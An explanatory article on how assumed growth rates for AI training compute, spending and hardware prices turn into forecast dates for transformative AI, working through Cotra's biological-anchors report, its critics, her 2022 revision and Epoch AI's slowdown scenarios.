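# How training-compute growth rates shaped forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

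## How does a growth rate for training compute become a forecast date?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In many AI forecasts, the forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a system with some chosen ability, assumes a growth rate for the largest training runs, and calculates the year in which those runs will reach that amount. People use this method to forecast AI timelines (when advanced AI will arrive) and takeoff (how quickly AI then goes from automating a modest share of tasks to automating all of them). The best-known example is the 2020 biological-anchors report, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

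Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months afterwards, and from late 2015 the largest runs seemed to follow a separate, slower trend. A forecaster therefore has to choose which period's growth rate to extend and the year in which fast growth ends. Either choice can move the forecast date by decades.

OpenAI's May 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* measured compute because it is easier to track than algorithms and data, which also drive AI progress. Anyone with enough detail about a training run can count its operations. Compute also correlates with results. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models came from larger scale. But a forecast date depends on how much compute a future system will need, which nobody can count, so forecasters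 have to argue for an estimate.

### Units and conversions

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Researchers estimate the total for a training run either by multiplying the operations per training example by the number of examples processed, or by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the running time and an estimate of the fraction of that speed used. OpenAI used both methods for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people treat as the start of deep learning. Both gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the first from 90 passes over 1.2 million images and the second from two graphics cards running for five to six days at a third of their peak speed.

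The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than AlexNet. Developers rarely publish this figure for their newest models, so the true maximum may be higher.

Growth rates usually come as doubling times, and two short formulas convert them. If compute doubles every *d* months, it doubles 12/*d* times a year:

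- yearly factor = 2^(12/*d*)
- orders of magnitude a year = 0.301 × 12/*d*, or about 3.6/*d*

The 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, so each doubling adds 0.301 orders of magnitude. A 6-month doubling time means two doublings a year, which is a factor of 4, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. The conversion also works in reverse. Training compute grew by nine orders of magnitude in the just under thirteen years between AlexNet and Grok 4, or 0.7 a year. Dividing 3.6 (12 months times 0.301) by 0.7 gives a doubling time of about 5 months.

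### The rates on offer

| Period and systems | Doubling time | Factor a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, before deep learning | about 20 months | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 2010–2022, deep-learning era | about 6 months | 4 | 0.60 |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale runs | about 10 months | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| 2012–2018, OpenAI's figure | 3.4 months | 11.6 | 1.06 |

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against publication date. The 20-month figure comes from 19 systems published before 2010 and roughly matches Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The 6-month figure comes from 72 models of ordinary size for their time. The 10-month figure comes from only 16 unusually large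 models, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and its 95% interval runs from 8 to 17 months. OpenAI's 3.4-month figure comes from a line fitted to 15 well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were published with enough detail to estimate it.

Forecasters can project training compute by starting from a known model and multiplying by the growth rate for each year that passes. Epoch AI did this from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020 after a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 4 times a year, the largest run would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, which is close to the projection, but it already had GPT-4 in its data when it settled on the rate. Its data from before GPT-3 gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models overall and 6.9 times for those in the running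 top ten by compute. From the same starting point, those rates give a March 2023 record of 8 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a ninefold difference after less than three years.

### What the growth consists of

Training compute is a product of three things:

training compute = money spent on chips × speed per dollar × length of the run

The cost of a training run can account for its length. If a developer rents its chips, or charges a run only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses up (the amortised cost), a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Training compute then equals spending times FLOP per dollar, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. This two-part formula is more convenient for forecasting, where the spending term is willingness to spend, the most that a developer would pay for the computation in one run.

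Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year since 2023. The last two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the growth in compute, and on a logarithmic scale spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. The growth rate of spending is uncertain, though. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that amortised cost has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

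Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips (1.69 times a year), longer runs (1.53) and faster chips (1.41). Run length has its own limit, because a long run misses the better chips and algorithms that appear while it is under way. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth the wait. If the trend since 2020 continues, runs will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years.

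FLOP per dollar grows more slowly and less smoothly. Epoch AI measured growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which means it doubled about every 20 months, as training compute did before 2010. Nearly all of the 2023 to 2025 gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of about 3 each year, with an interval from 2 to 6. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

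### Why spending cannot keep up its pace

Chips and algorithms can improve for decades without anyone spending a larger share of their income on them, but training budgets that multiply every year take a rising share of the economy. That share cannot pass 100%, and in practice it would stop far short of that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. If the cost of the largest run starts at a round $500 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, it passes $1 trillion in about six years and the output of the whole world, somewhat over $100 trillion a year, in about ten. Poleg's own series has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly twofold a year. At that pace, the cost would reach the same two marks in 11 and 18 years.

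Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) pointed out that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI had acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but it put the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion and considered absolute limits far away. Those limits are now much closer, since capital spending on AI alone is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. That spending covers far more than one training run, but another few years of fourfold growth would take it past the whole industry's current capital spending.

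Once spending on training compute stops rising as a share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy, a few percent a year. Training compute then grows only slightly faster than FLOP per dollar. Forecasters who model this slowdown have to specify a reversion date, the year when fast growth falls back towards the pace of Moore's law.

### From a rate to a date

Suppose that some future system needs ten orders of magnitude more training compute than today's largest run, with algorithms staying as they are. Ten orders of magnitude is 33 doublings, and the time they take depends only on the doubling time:

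- 3.4 months: about 9 years
- 6 months: about 17 years
- 10 months: about 28 years
- 20 months: about 55 years

Counted from late 2026, those answers range from 2036 to 2082. All four assume the same requirement, and each uses a growth rate carefully fitted to real data.

The limit on spending makes a constant rate over 17 years or more unlikely, so a more realistic path is fast at first and slower later. If compute doubles every 6 months for 8 years and every 20 months after that, the fast years cover 4.8 orders of magnitude. The remaining 5.2 orders of magnitude, at 0.18 a year, take nearly 29 years, for a total of about 37. If the fast growth lasts 12 years instead, it covers 7.2 orders of magnitude and the other 2.8 take about 15 years. The total is then about 27 years, so four more years of fast growth bring the forecast date forward by more than nine years.

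The general formula makes the reason visible. Write *R* for the requirement in orders of magnitude, *f* and *s* for the fast and slow rates in orders of magnitude a year, and *t* for the years of fast growth. The total time is

*T* = *t* + (*R* − *f* × *t*)/*s* = *R*/*s* − *t* × (*f*/*s* − 1)

With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, *f*/*s* is 20/6, or about 3.3. One year of fast growth therefore increases compute as much as 3.3 years of slow growth, so each extra year of fast growth brings the date forward by about 2.3 years. This holds as long as the fast growth ends before the requirement is met.

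The 2.3-year figure does not depend on *R*, the compute requirement. Two forecasters who disagree about how much compute advanced AI needs will still agree on how much sooner another year of fast growth would bring it, provided both expect growth to slow before the requirement is met. The requirement does affect the forecast date, because each additional order of magnitude adds 5.5 years if it falls in the slow period and 1.7 years if it falls in the fast one. The table gives the total years for three requirements.

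| Years of 6-month doubling before the drop to 20 months | 8 orders of magnitude | 10 orders of magnitude | 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 55 | 66 |
| 4 | 35 | 46 | 57 |
| 8 | 26 | 37 | 48 |
| 12 | 16 | 27 | 38 |
| No drop | 13 | 17 | 20 |

The slow rate matters as much as the fast one. Epoch AI has also used 1.35 times a year for the improvement in hardware per dollar, or a doubling every 28 months. With a doubling time of 28 months instead of 20, each extra year of fast growth is worth 3.6 years.

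Forecasters can test a proposed reversion date by estimating the cost of the last training run before growth slows. Over 8 years of 6-month doubling, compute grows about 65,000-fold. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 20 months, it grows 28-fold over the same period, so the cost of a run rises about 2,300-fold, from $500 million to about $1.2 trillion. After twelve years the cost would reach $57 trillion, around half of world output, which is not a serious possibility unless the economy has changed beyond recognition. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, and twelve years of the same growth from there ends at about $0.5 trillion. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore reasonably assume a longer period of fast growth than a forecaster in 2026 can, because much of the possible increase in spending has already happened.

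Algorithmic progress shrinks all of these gaps. If algorithms improve threefold every year and the same ten orders of magnitude are measured in effective compute, a 6-month doubling time for training compute gets there in about 9 years instead of 17, and a 20-month doubling time in about 15 instead of 55. The path that slows after 8 years takes about 10, and an extra year of fast growth brings the date forward by only about eight months. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same speed after compute growth slows. They may not, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same chips.

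## Which growth rates went into the 2020 biological-anchors forecast?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in September 2020. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every 6 months until it reached $1 billion in 2025, and then about every 2.3 years until it approached 1% of US GDP. She also assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train transformative AI every 2 to 3.5 years. Combined with her estimate of that compute requirement, these rates gave a median date for transformative AI of about 2050.

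### Requirement and affordability

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a single transformative model. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described transformative AI as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. She needed a probability distribution over the compute required to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and a projection of the largest training run anyone could afford in each later year. The probability that a developer could afford such a model by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's affordable compute.

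To estimate the requirement, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She used six interpretations of what counts as "training" a brain, called the biological anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation that one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with the brain's processing speed and as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes.

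The other three anchors, which carry most of the weight in the forecast, assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and scale up the training compute of existing networks. They differ in "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measured it by how long a person would need to take in the same data, which ranged from a second to about 17 minutes for the short horizon, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training a brain-scale model on tasks that take days to months of thought would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021.

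The medians of the six anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low.

### Spending

Cotra reached $1 billion by extending the recent pace. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's arguments to compare them with the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. At Cotra's prices, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, would have cost about $1 million to train. Growing from $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every 6 months. Cotra considered that pace consistent with recent growth in spending and with the resources of companies such as Google. She thought several companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a run based on promising research results alone. She expected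 someone to complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million.

For the years after 2025, Cotra stopped extrapolating and asked how much money a company could raise if it believed the next training run would produce a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large tech companies tend to have a market value of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of that ($100 billion to $500 billion). She expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving, so a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars seemed possible by 2040.

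A project's cost includes salaries, data and smaller experiments as well as the final training run. Cotra guessed that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, and settled on $100 billion for the run. The essay *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* objects that a clear prospect of building a transformative model sets an upper bound on the incentive to spend, whereas a median forecast should use a typical incentive.

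Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion over 15 years takes log₂(100) = 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra's text rounds this to "about two years", and Epoch AI's summary of her report repeats the 2-year figure. Hadshar uses 2.5 years, the value in the spreadsheet Cotra published with the report. Cotra confirmed to Hadshar that it made sense to treat this as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, a 2-year doubling time gives $181 billion in 2040, while a 2.5-year one gives $64 billion.

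Cotra capped the cost of a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows with that economy at 3% a year. She chose the cap by analogy with two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP at $233 billion in 2021. At 3% growth, the cap would reach about $410 billion in 2040 and $550 billion in 2050.

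The cap is more generous than the analogy suggests, because it applies only to the final training run. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as that run, a run at the cap implies a project costing 2% to 10% of GDP. The bottom of that range exceeds the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and most of the range exceeds Apollo's. Both were government programmes, while Cotra's calculation for 2040 concerns a single company.

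### The price of computation

Cotra's spreadsheet starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and doubles that figure every 2.5 years. She chose this rate as a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster, older one. From 2008 to 2018, hardware had improved at closer to one doubling every 3.5 years, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of hardware, so she was unwilling to extend the recent rate over a period several times longer than that decade. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on its predecessor, more in line with a doubling every 2 to 2.5 years.

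She expected a further one-time gain of about sixfold within 5 to 10 years as manufacturers adapted chips to deep learning. Moving data around a chip made up 70% to 80% of its cost, and designs with more localised memory might cut total cost threefold. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic might halve it again. She assumed prices would level off after about six orders of magnitude of improvement, which takes 50 years at this rate.

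Cotra considered this forecast the most likely to contain errors that existing information could reveal. She had not read the semiconductor industry's detailed price forecasts or interviewed a hardware expert. She trusted her numbers for years up to about 2040, but much less for later years.

### Algorithms and ImageNet

The rate for algorithmic progress had the weakest basis, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six leading image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet's original score on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the six results fit a halving in required compute about every 16 months. The study also found a halving every 13 months, over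 21 years, for software that solves a type of optimisation problem. Cotra's other source was Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas of computing, which Cotra's colleague Paul Christiano read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years. ImageNet is a narrow task with a clear score that large groups of researchers can optimise for directly. They can't do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one, so progress has to come indirectly through better image or language models. That progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment.

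She also capped the total gain from algorithms at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Anchors with a low compute requirement got the slowest progress and the lowest cap, since a method that is already close to efficient has less room to improve.

### The path from 2025 to 2050

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the affordable training compute. The last column converts this into effective compute with 2020 as the base year, using the medium-horizon anchor's assumption that the compute requirement halves every 2 years, up to a total gain of 1,000-fold. The calculation holds each rate constant until it reaches its ceiling, whereas Cotra's curves flatten gradually, so the later dates here come out somewhat early.

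| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10³³ |
| 2050 | $550 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10³² | 2.2 × 10³⁵ |

Spending keeps doubling every 2.3 years after 2040 and reaches the cap around 2045. The compute figure for 2025 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, whose training run cost well under $1 billion.

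The next table breaks the growth in effective compute into its sources, in orders of magnitude.

| Period | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 2025–2040 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 2040–2050 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.9 |

Spending provides more than two-thirds of the growth before 2025. From 2025 to 2040, spending, hardware and algorithms contribute fairly evenly, with algorithms slightly ahead, except that spending contributes most for anchors whose requirement halves every 3 or 3.5 years. In the 2040s, cheaper hardware provides nearly two-thirds of the growth because spending reaches its cap and algorithmic progress for the medium-horizon anchors has reached its limit.

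In Cotra's forecast, training compute, not counting algorithmic progress, doubles about every 5 months until 2025, every 14 months until the mid-2040s and every 27 months once spending reaches the cap. The first rate is slightly faster than the deep-learning era's doubling time of 6 months. The second is slower than the 10 months that Sevilla and colleagues later measured for large-scale runs. The forecast therefore contains a reversion date, and most of the slowdown comes in 2025. Epoch AI explains that Cotra started her projection in that year because she expected a rapid scale-up before it and slower growth afterwards.

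Each anchor's median becomes affordable when effective compute reaches it. The medians, halving times and ceilings below come from Cotra's report. The weights come from Epoch AI's summary, where some medians differ from Cotra's by up to a factor of ten. The years in the last column are calculated from the simplified path.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Largest gain from algorithms | Year affordable |
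|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 | 100-fold | 2036 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 | 10,000-fold | 2062 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 100,000-fold | 2077 |

The distribution around each median is wide, so the combined forecast is smoother than this list. Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

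The ceilings on algorithmic progress matter more than its speed. If every anchor used the unadjusted 16-month halving time from ImageNet, the medium-horizon requirement would reach its ceiling in 2033 instead of 2040, but that anchor's median would still become affordable in 2044. The other dates would be at most three years earlier. A forecaster who thinks Cotra was too pessimistic about algorithms has to raise the ceilings as well as the rate to get a much earlier date.

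The model uses a single number for each growth rate. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in 2022 that this made the forecast overconfident. Cotra did publish versions with different inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

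### Does the forecast reduce to Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. If hardware keeps improving for long enough, a developer can eventually afford almost any compute requirement, including a rerun of evolution. In the figures from that dispute, making compute about three orders of magnitude cheaper raises the chance of transformative AI from 34% to 52%, and another four orders of magnitude raise it to 78%.

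Scott Alexander replies on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one is still useful for calculating a date once they are granted. The numbers also look less damning per order of magnitude of compute. Each extra order of magnitude adds about 6 percentage points of probability, roughly what a distribution covering some 20 orders of magnitude should produce, whether the extra compute comes from chips or from money.

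The objection matters more for late dates than for early ones. If FLOP per dollar had stopped improving in 2025, the affordable training run would be 64 times smaller in 2040 and about 1,000 times smaller in 2050. The lifetime anchor's date of 2028 would hardly move, but the dates after 2040 would slip by decades. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her algorithmic rate on one paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong parameters. Astral Codex Ten now considers this the better half of the criticism, because algorithms turned out to be her largest error.

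### Would a new paradigm bypass the calculation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, rejected the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He did not believe that the computation performed by a brain or by evolution is a useful guide to how much a machine needs, since engineers reach the same result by different means. He also expected a kind of discovery that a steady halving time cannot represent. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, for example, but no trend in the efficiency of earlier machines would have predicted the date. He argued that if deep learning would lead to AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then.

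Yudkowsky also thought such estimates would always put advanced AI about 30 years away, right up until it arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, reports that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra's report does not make. Cotra calculated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods. She didn't claim they would build it that way, and any better method would bring the date forward. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* develops the point, treating the forecast as a limit on how long the wait is likely to be.

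That defence works if the forecast is only a bound, but Cotra's personal probabilities in 2020 were close to the model's output, so she also treated 2050 as her best guess. She recognised the problem Yudkowsky raised and thought it applied late in the century. She thought the model's probability was too high for the next few years, when unforeseen bottlenecks could arise, and too low for the distant future, by which time researchers would have found other routes.

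Astral Codex Ten finds that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred by 2026, and that progress has stayed measurable in effective compute, as Cotra's method requires. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI would come well before 2050 looks more accurate than Cotra's median. He gave two ways this could happen, a new paradigm or early success with deep learning, and the evidence so far favours the second.

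### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Most of her reasons concerned the compute requirement rather than growth rates.

The most important change was a lower bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since a field that progresses ten times faster would soon produce the broader system. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and AI research seemed easier to learn from short tasks. The lower bar also weakened her main argument for long horizons. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which she expected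 to require training on many long episodes. She now thought the first such models could do without that ability.

Her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was also too low. It used the V100, a 2018 chip that was already being replaced by the A100, which offered 2 to 3 times as much compute per dollar. She had used rental prices, but big companies paid 2 to 3 times less. Developers were also getting about half of a chip's peak speed, rather than the third she had assumed. Taking 2.5 for each of the first two factors and 1.5 for the last gives a correction of about 9, which raises the 2025 figure from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, the value Hadshar lists for 2022. On the simplified path, this correction moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2040 with every growth rate unchanged.

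Some of the news pointed to longer timelines. Tech companies had suffered a market downturn, and a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely to her than in 2020. New research on scaling also suggested that a brain-sized model would need more training data than she had assumed.

The revised probabilities rise by nearly 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only 1 point a year until 2050. When readers questioned the sudden drop, Cotra attributed it to spending. Budgets were growing quickly because they had started low, and each year of rapid growth put many more of the possible compute requirements within reach. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on a run and could not keep increasing spending at that rate. One reader agreed that growth must slow at some point,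 but replied that a drop right at 2040 made sense only for someone confident of the date. Spreading the slowdown over a range of years would make the yearly increase in probability shrink more gradually.

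## What if the deep-learning-era pace continues for a while and then falls back to Moore's law?

A 2022 projection by Epoch AI used a range of dates for the slowdown instead of a single date. It kept Cotra's estimates of the compute that transformative AI would need, but replaced her forecasts of spending and prices with the measured growth of training compute. It assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every 6 months for another 8 to 18 years, then slow to one doubling about every 20 months. On those assumptions, the largest training run passes the median of Cotra's anchors around August 2046.

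The range of 8 to 18 years comes from an older calculation about money.

### How long can anyone pay for the trend?

Three quantities determine how long a fast trend stays affordable: the cost of the largest run today, the highest cost anyone would accept, and the speed at which the cost rises. The cost rises as runs get bigger and falls as computation gets cheaper, so

years left = log₁₀(highest acceptable cost / present cost) / (growth in compute − growth in FLOP per dollar)

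with both growth rates in orders of magnitude a year.

Carey (*Interpreting AI compute trends*, 2018) made this calculation for the trend that OpenAI had just reported, using a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about one order of magnitude a year. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run but only every 12 years more recently, so Carey used both figures as a range. Carey estimated that the largest experiment, DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had put the cost of the hardware at up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting Google's chips at the public price for the final run would also have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

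Carey set two ceilings on spending. The US government might spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, by analogy with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. A private company might spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach the government's ceiling in 5 to 6 years and a company's in 3.5 to 4.5. If specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last 3 to 4 years longer. Carey's range was therefore 3.5 to 10 years from 2018.

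Carey made a small error in calculating how quickly costs rise, multiplying by the 0.97 years that compute takes to grow tenfold instead of dividing by it. With the correction, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years rather than every 1.1 to 1.4. This brings the government's limit forward to 4.5 to 5.5 years but hardly changes the conclusion.

Two years before Cotra's report, Carey also asked what the trend would reach before it ended. Simulating a human brain for 18 years at 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. But published estimates of the speed needed ran from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, and at the highest estimate the trend would end before reaching a simulated childhood. Rerunning evolution was even further away. Carey expected Moore's law to take over once the fast trend stopped,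 and at that pace rerunning evolution was many decades off. Epoch AI's projection also has a fast phase followed by Moore's law.

Carey described the limits as upper bounds, and the trend broke well before reaching them. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have grown several hundredfold. The cost of training does not explain the shortfall, since GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars.

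Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's original analysis. They used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and Google's advertised rental price for its TPU chips. At that price, 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day) cost about $450. They assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, which keeps the estimates low. A run on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. The table shows when a single run would cost as much as some very large projects if prices stayed constant.

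| Comparison | Cost | Date when one run costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, at the same share of GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | | June 2026 |

Cheaper computation would add less than a year before a training run cost as much as US GDP. That point would move from June to November 2026 if FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser doubted that prices would fall that fast. Amazon's cloud prices for graphics chips had not dropped since at least 2017, and Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more standard 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100. Nvidia's newest chips trained models two to three times faster than those of 2017, but they did so by calculating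 with less precise numbers, and that method was close to its limit.

A calculation based on chip supply gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year and that a chip lasted three years. By December 2025, a training run on the trend line would have needed all of those chips for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved that date by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years.

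They also suspected that the trend had already broken. GPT-3 used about 3,600 of the daily units described above, while the trend line predicted 20,000 for the largest model at that date. At a 3.4-month doubling time, GPT-3 was about eight months behind. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. The dates in the table are therefore for a trend line that real training runs had already fallen below.

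### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI repeated Carey's analysis with the deep-learning era's 6-month doubling time. This slower trend can continue for longer, and how much longer now depends heavily on how quickly computation gets cheaper.

| Scenario | Years for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Years of 6-month doubling left, from 2022 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
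| Bearish | 12 | very few | about 8 | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 | about 3 | about 12 | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 | about 6 | about 18 | 0.05 |

Carey's starting cost of $10 million and ceiling of $200 billion reproduce these numbers. The cost has to rise 20,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. In the bearish scenario, compute grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and FLOP per dollar by 1/12, or 0.08, so the cost rises by 0.52 a year and reaches the ceiling in 8.3 years. The same calculation gives 9.4 years for the middle scenario and 12.2 for the bullish one. Specialised chips extend these to about 12 and 18 years, which corresponds to one-time gains of about 25-fold and 130-fold.

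Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which makes computation ten times cheaper in 8.3 years. That rate falls between the bearish and middle scenarios, closer to the middle one, but Epoch AI gave the bearish scenario three-quarters of the weight. It described the weights only as best guesses. The weighted average of 8, 12 and 18 years is 9.3 years, which puts the typical reversion date around 2031. Each scenario is a spread of dates, and the projection combines the three spreads in proportion to their weights.

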